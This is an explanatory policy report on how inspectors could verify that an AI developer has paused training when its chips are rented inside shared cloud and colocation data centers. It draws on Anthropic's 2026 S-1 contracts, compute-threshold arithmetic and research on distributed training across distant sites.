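# Inspecting an AI developer's computing clusters inside shared cloud and colocation data centers

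## Why developers train in other companies' buildings, and what inspectors would have to show

Inspecting a shared data center means finding out what one customer's computers are doing in a building that several customers use. In AI governance, the problem arises when a developer promises to stop training new models and other parties want proof. Some of the largest developers rent most of their chips, which sit in other companies' buildings, perhaps a few meters from the machines of a hospital or a rival AI company. Inspectors would have to establish that the developer had stopped training while the building's owner and its other customers, who had made no such promise, carried on as before. Researchers have written a lot about verifying limits on AI computing, but very little about how to do it when the developer shares a data center with other customers.

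Training produces a model. Over weeks or months, software adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the model performs well on a large body of data. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a customer's question. Both run on AI chips, processors such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A large training run needs thousands of them in a cluster, a group of chips with fast links between them. Most of these chips can do either job, so nobody can tell which one a rack of servers is doing by looking at it.

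The provider is the company that owns or runs the building or the chips and rents them out. Its customers, including the developer, are tenants. A tenant of a cloud service never physically handles the machines. It sends a request, and the provider's control plane (the management software that assigns chips, storage and network links) allots it chips somewhere in the provider's fleet.

### Why developers rent

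OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who owns the world's AI chips and who uses them. The companies they rent from include the hyperscalers (very large cloud providers) Microsoft, Amazon and Google, as well as Oracle and CoreWeave. CoreWeave is the largest of the neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Ownership is becoming more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

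Speed is a major reason developers rent data center space. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip; one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3.) Few companies could construct their own buildings that fast. *Activating the Colo Model*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes growing numbers of companies turning to colocation because it is faster and cheaper than building. In colocation, the tenant brings its own hardware and rents space, power and cooling. Lawfare reports that vacancies have been near zero for three years and that tenants take what they can get. Organizations that train AI models spread the work over several types of facility, according to Uptime Institute's industry survey *No single hosting model dominates AI training*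 (2026).

### Five hosting arrangements

An inspection would be easier the more cleanly the developer's hardware is separated from everyone else's. Contracts vary, but the table below lists the usual arrangements from most to least separable. A cloud region, which appears in the fourth row, is a group of data centers that a provider sells as one location.

| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who holds the keys | Who can see the work | Who else is present |
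|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole site on lease to one developer | The developer, or a provider that bought them for it | The developer, or the provider's guards under the lease | The developer; the provider sees at least the site's power use | Maintenance staff and contractors |
| Single hall on lease | The developer, or a neocloud that rents the hall | The provider for the building, the tenant for the hall | The tenant; the provider sees the hall's power and cooling | Tenants of other halls, often on the same power and cooling plant |
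| Locked cage in a colocation building | The tenant | The provider for the building, the tenant for the cage | The tenant; the provider sees power draw and temperature | Other companies' cages on the same floor |
| Reserved chips in a cloud region | The provider | The provider | The tenant; the control plane records which account holds which chips | Many other tenants, and sometimes the provider's own AI teams |
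| Chips by the hour | The provider | The provider | The tenant; the control plane keeps a record of each rental | Many other tenants, some of whom may use the same chip later that day |

The tenant boundary (the line between one tenant's hardware and everyone else's) changes from a perimeter fence at the top of the table to a wall, then a wire cage, and finally entries in the provider's software. An inspector can walk around a cage, but hourly rental has no physical boundary, and an inspector can learn where the boundary was yesterday only from the provider's records.

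A colocation landlord knows little about its tenants' computing. The monitoring system described in Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2026), for instance, collects data on power draw at each circuit, temperature and humidity across cabinets and cages, and the state of the mechanical and electrical plant. A cloud provider knows which account had which chips and for how long, because it bills for them. The sites that are easiest to fence off therefore tend to be where the landlord can tell inspectors least about how the chips are used, while the fullest records are for cloud regions, which have no fence.

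Rental arrangements can also have several layers. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents computing from neoclouds and passes it on to its own customers, and a neocloud may itself lease the hall where the chips stand. A developer at the end of such a chain may have no contract with the landlord, who may never have heard of it. Lists of chip owners don't identify these developers either, since Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the cloud company rather than the laboratory that uses them. Some providers also compete with the developers they rent to. Google rents chips to Anthropic while training its own models, and SpaceX, which bought the developer xAI, now rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google.

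### Why the buildings stay on during a pause

Data centers would still be running during a pause on training, so satellite images and electricity bills would be weaker evidence of the pause than if the buildings had emptied. OpenAI serves about a billion users, and Epoch AI estimates that roughly half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training and half to inference. The inference work would be the same the day after a pause began.

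Much of the other half might stay on as well. One way to enforce a pause, described in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, is to require companies to spend all their computing on inference. A milder plan, in Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), moves chips from research to serving customers. In their worked example, the share of a company's computing used to make models more capable falls from 66% to 20%, the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share sitting idle stays at 7%. From outside, a data center that complied with either plan would look much like one that did not.

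A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require owners to power down AI hardware wherever inspectors could not get sufficient assurance about its use. That fallback is workable at a site with a single tenant. In a cloud region, it would cut off customers who are not party to any agreement, unless inspectors could first identify which chips were the developer's. Being able to identify those chips would already solve a good part of the inspection problem.

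### Three tasks

Inspectors would need a complete list of the sites where the developer has computing, including any it left out of its declaration. At each site, they would need enough access to judge what the developer's hardware is doing without exposing anyone else's. They would also need evidence that the training has not moved to another tenant's account. That tenant could be a partner, a subsidiary or a front customer, meaning a company that rents capacity in its own name for someone else's use.

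*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, gives the most careful breakdown of AI verification so far. It covers large-scale use, defined as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. A "Prover" declares its computing to a "Verifier," who must confirm that the declared uses follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. To check the declared uses, the Verifier must confirm that the Prover really did what it declared (Subgoal 1.A) and that the declared work has the properties the rules require (1.B). Undeclared uses could take place on clusters of computing equipment that the Verifier knows about (2.A) or on clusters that it does not (2.B). Because a data center is a facility that can host several clusters, an unknown cluster could sit inside a known AI data center (2.B.1) or stand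 alone somewhere else (2.B.2).

The complete list of sites corresponds to Subgoal 2.B. For a developer that rents, listing space inside known data centers matters at least as much as listing hidden sites, because a second hall in a well-known building is far easier to obtain than a hidden site. Confined access would let inspectors do the work of Subgoals 1.A and 2.A on the developer's declared chips, by confirming that the supposed inference is inference and that nothing else is running, but it is not a separate subgoal. Baker and colleagues put great weight on confidentiality, but mainly to protect the Prover's models, data and code from the Verifier. In a shared building, third parties also have secrets to protect, and they have not agreed to the inspection.

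The scheme fits less neatly when work moves between tenants. Suppose a developer declares 20,000 chips in one hall, and a front customer rents 5,000 in the hall next door to train a model for that developer. To the provider, the second hall is a known cluster with a paying customer, so the problem is an undeclared use (2.A). Compared with the developer's declaration, it is an undeclared cluster in a known data center (2.B.1). Under a treaty that binds everyone, the label would hardly matter, because inspectors would report prohibited training in the second hall whoever had paid for it. When only one developer has made a promise, training there is legitimate unless that developer is behind it, so inspectors have to find out who the training is for as well as what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues touch on this in their definition of a cluster, which requires a single entity to control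 the chips but allows them to be in many places. Establishing control depends largely on contracts, payments and people, so sensors on the chips can't do it alone.

Inspectors can't make up for neglecting one of these tasks by doing another well. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat picks the subgoal where detection is least likely, so the regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part. Excellent inspections of declared halls would push a dishonest developer toward an unlisted site or a borrowed account. The developer might also use a little of each, a case that Baker and colleagues admit their rule of thumb leaves out.

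### Why one tenant is harder to inspect than a whole building

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements treat the data center or the state as the unit of inspection. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use the United States and China checking on each other as an example. Their low-technology option would send international inspectors into data centers to count the chips and set up cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips do not leave. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also treat states as the parties, and would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centers. They judge that rules on data center computing are not verifiable today but could be after five years of serious effort.

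Most of the technical methods also monitor the facility as a whole. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for the rhythm of training in a facility's electricity use. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide, their method caught at least 96% of training runs against a declared inference workload, with a false alarm rate of 1%. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic between a data center's clusters and the outside world, but does not cover undeclared computing. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* would regroup a declared facility's chips into small pods and throttle traffic between each pod and the outside, to make training a much larger model there uneconomic.

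These methods are much less effective when the promise covers only one tenant. A count of the chips in a building does not show who is using them, and a cloud provider can reassign a chip to another customer without moving it, so a camera would miss the change. A power meter on the whole facility would raise the same alarm for another tenant's lawful training run as for the developer's secret one. Throttling traffic across the building would also slow down tenants who are allowed to train. All three methods could still work in a site or hall used only by the developer, with its own meters and network links.

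Two recent proposals do start from the company. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants AI companies to report regularly how they divide their computing among research, safety work and customers. Outside auditors would check the reported division and confirm that the company has no hidden computing beyond it. Dean and Larsen add a procedure in which the company logs every GPU-hour it uses, sorts the entries by purpose and publishes the totals for an auditor to verify. This comes closer to addressing the problem of the single tenant than any proposal built around data centers. But the company keeps the log itself, and a chip it uses through someone else's account would not appear there. Dean and Larsen list such external compute among the attacks that worry them most, partly because it can happen without any intent to deceive.

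Inspectors would also need permission to enter. A developer can offer only the access its contracts allow, whereas a government that signs a treaty can order every data center on its territory to admit inspectors. The law firm Morgan Lewis advises parties to a colocation agreement to spell out access controls and audit rights, and a right for outside inspectors would presumably have to go into the same clauses. Cloud providers are stricter. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, does not let customers tour its data centers because, it says, a visit by one customer would expose many others to a third party. Instead, an independent auditor checks the physical security controls, and customers read the auditor's report.

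## Where one developer's computing sits: Anthropic's contracts and sites

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rents its computing, and its arrangements are well documented because it had to describe its suppliers to investors in 2026. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public first files a registration statement, known as an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, then updated it in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 2 and in a second amendment, *S-1/A-2*, on November 10.

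Anthropic has not promised to stop training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Anthropic's contracts still help show what inspectors would face if it or a similar company made such a promise.

Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). It had also agreed to leases worth roughly $321.4 billion that were still to begin when that period ended. It runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD.

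### How much Anthropic has committed to spend

The total for Anthropic's planned compute spending depends on the version of its filing. Reuters saw a confidential draft in September, and KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* carried the Reuters figure of at least $518 billion over a decade, with six partners. Anthropic left the total blank in the October 26 version, and outside estimates differed. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counted between $542 billion and $567 billion, while Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion. Global Data Center Hub points out that the measures in the filing overlap and can't be added together, so the published totals covered different layers of spending. Anthropic then gave a figure of $895.4 billion on November 2. Eight days later it was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion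 Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

Much of that money is for capacity that does not exist yet. In the November 10 version, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. Some of the money may never be spent. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that about $213.8 billion of the November 2 total came from agreements that could still be terminated, or that depended on a supplier first getting financing, facilities or regulatory approval.

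The total includes buildings that don't exist yet, so it is an unreliable guide to current sites. The contracts are more useful as advance notice of new ones. Anthropic generally buys computing 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so inspectors should expect a site contracted this winter to appear on the developer's list in 2028 or a little earlier.

### What it owes the three big clouds

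The November 2 amendment gives minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists them with the exit terms. The table also includes SpaceX, but its figure is a maximum and comes from the October 26 version.

| Provider | Amount | Period | How the contract can end early or shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it pays the difference |
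| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Amazon commits a material breach and fails to fix it; Anthropic also pays any shortfall |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Microsoft breaches the contract, or fails to deliver a block of capacity |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 through 2029 | Either party gives 90 days' notice, once an initial period is over |

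Google's minimum leaves out a further order of TPU computing for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic estimates at $125 billion to $150 billion.

The three minimums come to $276.2 billion, or about $34 billion a year by Sean's arithmetic, and Anthropic owes them whether or not it uses the chips. During a pause it would go on paying for hardware it could no longer train on, so it would have a strong reason to use that hardware for inference. But it might not find enough customers, and its existing ones can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If they did, Anthropic would have idle chips it had already paid for, and a dishonest developer in that position could train on them without signing a new contract.

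These contracts identify the supplier, but often not the building the chips are in. Amazon's deal is for up to 5 gigawatts, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, far more than any single AI data center now draws. Some of that capacity may be at sites that are easy to fence off. In October 2025 Amazon announced that Project Rainier, a cluster it built for Anthropic with a large campus in Indiana, was running on nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips. Other parts of the capacity could be in any of Amazon's data centers. Chips supplied under a Microsoft contract could even be in a building that Microsoft does not run, because Microsoft rents some of its GPUs from other companies. In late October it told investors that some of this rented capacity was behind schedule.

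### Colossus 1 and Colossus II

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX show how quickly a simple site can become complicated. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic was badly short of computing. SpaceX had unused chips and wanted to earn money from them before its stock-market listing, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). In May the companies announced a deal that gave Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee. PitchBook (2026) gives its size as more than 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 megawatts.

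This site is close to ideal for an inspector because it has one tenant, one fence and one electricity meter. Inspectors could also check the published numbers against each other. Three hundred megawatts divided by 220,000 GPUs is about 1.4 kilowatts each, which is roughly what an H100 needs, including its share of the power for the server, network and cooling. If Anthropic had declared 150,000 GPUs there, the power draw would have seemed too high.

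Anthropic and SpaceX expanded their deal within weeks, and Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, traced Anthropic's capacity in SpaceX's filings to two clusters. In its stock-market filing, SpaceX lists Anthropic's capacity at Colossus II alongside the training of Grok 5, a model SpaceX is building. Epoch AI ranked Colossus II as the largest operating AI data center in September 2026, with an estimated 946 megawatts of power for computing equipment.

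If only Anthropic had promised to stop training, SpaceX could lawfully keep training Grok 5 at Colossus II, so a meter on the whole site would be of little use. Inspectors would need to know which halls or racks were Anthropic's, and SpaceX would have to allow them near its own most valuable work.

Any list of sites could soon be out of date because of the termination clause. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that either party could end the expanded deal on 90 days' notice when SpaceX disclosed it in May, at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. By November 2 there were two agreements, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Anthropic could give notice on the first in January 2027 and leave by early April, and give notice on the second in March and leave by the end of May. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to give up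 this capacity first, because it is expensive and Anthropic intends to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity.

When a tenant leaves, the chips stay where they are. SpaceX could use them for its own training the next day, and activity that had been a violation in those racks would become ordinary business. Inspectors would need the exact handover date for each block of chips and would have to update the list of declared sites at least every quarter.

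### Anthropic Direct and the smaller providers

Anthropic also wants to depend less on cloud companies that compete with it. Under its Anthropic Direct program, it leases chips and puts them in dedicated facilities that other companies operate for it. Forlini reports that these partners secure the land, power and buildings, then manage the data centers for as long as Anthropic uses them. She puts the rent over the five-year leases at $125.2 billion, excluding interest. The first facility opened in 2026, and Anthropic names Fluidstack, a neocloud, as a provider of development and operations services.

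Anthropic expects these dedicated facilities to make up a growing share of its computing. That would suit inspectors, but the records are scattered. One company may own the building, another may own the chips and a third may run the site, while only Anthropic knows what the chips are doing. *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) describes one such arrangement, in which the investors Macquarie and GIC fund and own new American data centers and Anthropic pays rent. In another, which Augment described in June as still unconfirmed, a company set up for the purpose would borrow about $36 billion, buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for sites reportedly in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana.

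Anthropic also commits to the buildings first and chooses most of the chips later. A declared site could therefore be empty for months and then fill with chips over a few weeks. If inspectors counted the chips on their first visit and didn't return until the following year, their count would be nearly useless. They would do better to count chips as they were delivered.

Anthropic may also have many sites. In June, *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* (US News) relayed a report that Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary leases in the United States with a combined capacity of over 1 gigawatt. That suggests an average of perhaps 80 megawatts per lease, about a quarter the size of Colossus 1. Cape Fear Advisors also found a 401-megawatt lease in Kentucky in filings by TeraWulf, a data center company.

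Neoclouds supply some of Anthropic's remaining computing. In September, Deutscher (2026) reported the largest of these contracts on public record in *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.1 after inking $35B cloud deal with Lambda*. Two months later, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda still depended on Lambda securing a lease on the building that would house the computing. Anthropic's commitment to another neocloud, Nscale, obliged Nscale to make its best efforts to find financing.

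### Sorting the contracts by hosting arrangement

The table sorts these contracts and sites into the five hosting arrangements. Some of the sorting is inferred, because a contract for "capacity" can mean a whole building or a few rows of racks in one.

| Arrangement | Anthropic's contracts and sites | Location on public record |
|---|---|---|
| Whole site on lease to one developer | Colossus 1, as first announced; Anthropic Direct facilities; probably the Macquarie and GIC sites | Memphis for Colossus 1; for most of the others, a state at best |
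| Single hall on lease | Possibly Lambda and TeraWulf, either of which could instead be a whole site | Kentucky for TeraWulf |
| Locked cage in a colocation building | No clear example | None |
| Reserved chips in a cloud region | Google, Amazon and Microsoft; Colossus II is similar, with SpaceX as both provider and neighbor | Indiana for part of Amazon's capacity; the Memphis area for Colossus II |
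| Chips by the hour | No known contract | None |

Anthropic may still use the arrangements whose rows are empty. It has guaranteed up to $500 million of one colocation provider's power contract, so it probably has hardware in that company's buildings, in a cage or a larger space. Hourly rental creates no future obligation, so it wouldn't appear in a table of commitments even if Anthropic rented many chips that way.

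Measured by spending, the largest share of Anthropic's future computing is near the two ends of the table, in dedicated sites and cloud regions. Inspectors would need a method for each, and a developer that wanted to cheat could choose which of the two to use.

### The orchestration layer

Anthropic has also built software that can move work between all these places. Forlini reports that this "proprietary orchestration layer," as Anthropic calls it, assigns work to chips across the company's cloud providers. Anthropic says the software took years of investment. It keeps costs down and makes the company less dependent on any one supplier.

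Software of this kind generally tracks the chips that each provider has allotted to the company, takes in jobs from researchers and products, and sends each job to a group of chips that can run it at a reasonable cost. Inference is easy to move because each customer's request is small and a copy of the model can run in many places. A large training run is harder to move because all its chips have to work in step. But engineers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model and the state of its training, so they can stop a run in one cluster and resume it in another. Switching to a different family of chips requires different low-level code. Anthropic already maintains code for four families, although it may not be equally ready to train on all of them.

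Inspectors who visited one site at a time would miss a training run that moved between sites to avoid them. If they inspected a Google site on Monday and an Amazon site on Thursday, Anthropic could train at Amazon on Monday, save a checkpoint, and continue at Google on Thursday. Inspectors would find no sign of the run at either site, and the chip counts would be correct because no hardware had moved. They would need evidence from all the declared sites for the same hours, which means either continuous monitoring or records that cover the days between visits.

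The software that assigns Anthropic's jobs to chips should also help inspectors get records of those jobs. It needs data on which chips are free and what is already running, so Anthropic probably has a central record of its jobs across all the providers connected to the software. Google and Amazon can each see only the chips that Anthropic uses in their own clouds. If a job moved from one to the other, it would appear to end in one company's records and a new job would appear to start in the other's, but Anthropic's central record should show a single job. It is not publicly known how much detail Anthropic keeps or for how long.

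Such a record would not be enough by itself, because Anthropic controls the software and could alter the entries or start a job outside it. Inspectors would have to compare the record with the providers' own figures. If the central record showed Anthropic using 240,000 chip-hours at Google on a given day and Google had allotted it 260,000, someone would have to account for the other 20,000, which could be due to idle chips, failed machines or a secret job. This check resembles how a financial auditor compares a company's books with its bank statements, but no proposal for verifying AI agreements appears to have considered using a developer's orchestration records in this way.

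### How OpenAI compares

OpenAI's computing is similarly spread out, although it started with a single supplier. Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI and its largest provider, received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in the accounts that Cape Fear Advisors examined. By the end of 2025, OpenAI also had contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon, with the Amazon contract worth $38 billion over seven years.

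OpenAI's best-known site is the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. The infrastructure company Crusoe developed the buildings, and Oracle supplies and runs the computing that OpenAI uses there. In September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and the investor SoftBank announced five more sites, including locations in Texas, New Mexico and Ohio. An inspector might need the cooperation of three companies to enter one of these sites, as at an Anthropic Direct facility.

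Anthropic and OpenAI share suppliers, so a cloud region that holds Anthropic's work could easily hold OpenAI's too. If only one of them had promised to stop training, inspectors checking that promise might have to avoid seeing its closest competitor's secrets.

### Details missing from the filings

Companies write an S-1 to show investors how much they owe, to whom and when, but inspectors need more physical facts. An S-1 may not even name every supplier. Anthropic reported $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026 without naming the provider, and SpaceX reported revenue of about $5.0 billion from a "Customer B." Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic, but neither company's filing links the two figures. Inspectors could use such matches to compile a list of sites from suppliers' filings, but only for suppliers that have to publish accounts.

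Published accounts of Anthropic's filing don't include the street addresses of its data centers or identify the halls it occupies in shared buildings. Without knowing the hall, an inspector who had the right address still wouldn't know which part of the building to inspect.

They also don't give the number of chips at each site, and the payments are a poor way to estimate it. SpaceX's original fee of $1.25 billion a month is about $1.7 million an hour. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 570,000 GPUs, and at $6 for about 285,000. SpaceX did not disclose how many GPUs the fee covered or whether Anthropic had exclusive use of them. Inspectors relying on the payments alone could misjudge the GPU count for this one contract by more than the total number of GPUs in Colossus 1.

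## How much unseen computing would be enough to break a pause

Inspectors will never account for all of a developer's computing, because chips fail, logs have gaps and some machines sit idle. They need to know how large the unexplained part can get before it could hide the training the developer promised not to do. The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its nuclear inspections around a similar threshold, a "significant quantity" of material, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI chips, but we can estimate one with simple arithmetic.

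### The size of a training run

Engineers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second. For an H100 it is 989 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic, the figure *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses to define an H100-equivalent. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. For a large run, 40% is a reasonable assumption.

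Suppose a developer hides 50,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. If each chip averages about 3.96 × 10^14 operations per second, together they could perform about 1.5 × 10^26 operations. A run of 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) would need about 32,500 H100s for the same 90 days, or 70 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip allocated for one hour.

About 15% of the 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 could do the 10^26 run in 90 days, and all of them could do it in two weeks. Inspectors could account for 98% of OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents and still miss a run of this size. At an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $210 million, which would also be easy to overlook in a large developer's spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing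 by 4x per year*, so the run would add about 2% to that quarter's bill.

A developer could use fewer chips by training for longer, but a slow run risks being overtaken by a rival that starts later with better hardware and software. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula from Epoch AI to estimate the longest run worth attempting. The limit in years is 1 divided by the sum of the annual growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At today's rates it is about four and a half months, and a 10^26 run of that length needs roughly 21,000 H100s. Rahman estimates that a strict international agreement that slowed all three growth rates would raise the limit to 740 days, and the same run would then need only about 4,000. Slow cheating would therefore be more attractive under a pause that bound everyone than if only one developer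 had paused, because that developer's rivals would keep advancing.

### What a leading model takes now

Governments have treated 10^26 operations as the threshold for an unusually large training run. Until January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report runs above that size, and California's SB 53 still uses the same number. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier.

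The forum user backslashN pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software adjusts it toward the attempts that succeed. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have taken more than 10^26, and guessed 3 × 10^26 for one of them. Even so, a developer could meaningfully break a pause with far fewer than 32,500 chips. Anthropic has argued since June for a regulatory threshold of 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A training run of that size would take about 3,250 H100s for 90 days.

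The draft treaty also cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as researchers find better methods. At that rate, a model that needs 32,500 chips today would need about 10,800 next year and 3,600 the year after. Even if a developer that paused alone stopped its own research, it could still read its rivals' published work, so inspectors would have to tighten their standard every year.

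### How the promise changes the answer

If the developer has promised only to avoid training runs above a certain size, inspectors can add up the chip-hours they can't explain at every site and check that the total is too small for a prohibited run. A ban at 10^26 allows quite a lot of error. Such a ban also leaves research untouched, which Lifland sees as a serious weakness. If training runs stop while software keeps improving, the unused improvements pile up in what he calls a "software overhang" and could produce a sudden jump when training resumes.

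A cap on research computing would deal with that problem, but inspectors would have more to count. Dean and Larsen count experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and any internal use of AI that helps with these as research computing. Many of the experiments are small and can run anywhere. Inspectors need a reliable total for the company's computing because what matters is the share these experiments use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its computing, which could serve as a baseline.

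Dean and Larsen think that a robust audit could keep the error to about 6%, even if the company were trying to cheat. They favor a research cap of around 15%, which they roughly estimate would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research) by a year if it began in January 2027. If the 6% is a share of all the company's computing, a developer could reach 21% instead of 15%, and the cap would still achieve much of its purpose. For a company with 1.7 million H100-equivalents, though, 6% is about 100,000, enough for three 10^26 runs at once, so the same audit could be useless for enforcing a ban on large runs.

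Even a small amount of hidden computing could break a promise to stop all training. The developer already has finished models, and further reinforcement learning could improve them with much less computing than training a new one would take. Rahman notes that this stage is also easier to spread over separate machines than pretraining, the first and largest stage. The draft treaty would ban further training of existing models above 10^23 operations, which 33 H100s, housed in five ordinary servers, could do in 90 days. Inspectors can't expect to find five servers' worth of missing chip-hours in the records of a company with a million chips, so they would have to rely largely on interviews and whistleblowers to check a promise this broad. The alternative is to turn the chips off. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, expects that a treaty to pause training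 today would probably require shutting data centers down, because the technical tools for checking their work aren't ready.

The table gives the number of H100s needed to reach each threshold in 90 days at 40% utilization.

| Operations | H100s for 90 days | Where the threshold appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 32,500 | California's SB 53; most 2026 Claude models took less |
| 10^25 | 3,250 | The EU AI Act; Anthropic's proposal since June 2026 |
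| 10^24 | 325 | Draft treaty: ban on larger training runs |
| 10^23 | 33 | Draft treaty: ban on larger runs that further train an existing model |
| 10^22 | 3 | Draft treaty: larger runs need approval and monitoring |

### Training across distant sites

These calculations give the number of chips but not where they have to be. Until recently, a large run had to be in one place, because the chips exchange results after every step and need very fast links. DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, greatly reduces that traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model, often for dozens or hundreds of steps, then calculates how the copy's weights have changed. The sites combine these changes into one update to the shared model, and each continues from the new version.

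Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a way to train a model across sites without making them wait for each other. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived, and a site that drops out can rejoin later. Google trained models of up to 9 billion parameters this way, using about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. The results matched ordinary training, with a 5-billion-parameter model averaging 69.8 on text tests, against 70.1 for the ordinary version. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent hardware failures, the new method kept 88% of the computing doing useful work, compared with 58% for the standard one.

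Two other experiments in that paper are especially relevant to inspectors. In one, the researchers combined two generations of Google's chips in a single run. In the other, they added borrowed chips when these became available and released them afterward. Training took 62% of the normal time when the run had four times its usual capacity for half of the work. A developer that rents from several providers could use the same technique to train on whichever of their chips were idle on a given night.

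Other experiments have covered longer distances or been larger. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, with no loss of quality on standard tests. According to Rahman, the largest published run based on DiLoCo is Covenant-72B, which took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, still only about a two-hundredth of 10^26, and spent 94.5% of its time computing rather than communicating.

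Spreading training across sites tends to lower the model's quality. In a small experiment reported in *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025), two machines cut their traffic from about 200,000 gigabytes to 94 by synchronizing every 128 steps instead of every step. The model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text, rose from 34.1 to 35.4, and it reached 36.4 when the machines synchronized every 512 steps. With four machines, synchronizing every 128 steps did slightly better than the ordinary method, so small differences in these tests may be noise. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) summarizes a more consistent finding that, for the same amount of computing, quality falls as the number of sites or the gap between synchronizations grows.

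Rahman estimates that a 10^25 FLOP training run over links of 100 megabits per second, slower than many home connections, would cost about three times as much as the same run in one place. Developers that rent whole halls would have much faster links and could use a few large sites instead of many small ones, so splitting up a run should add less to their costs. Rahman also cites a 2025 feasibility study by Sevilla and Troynikov, who concluded that developers could synchronize 23 large data centers, drawing 10 gigawatts in total, over 4,800 kilometers of fiber.

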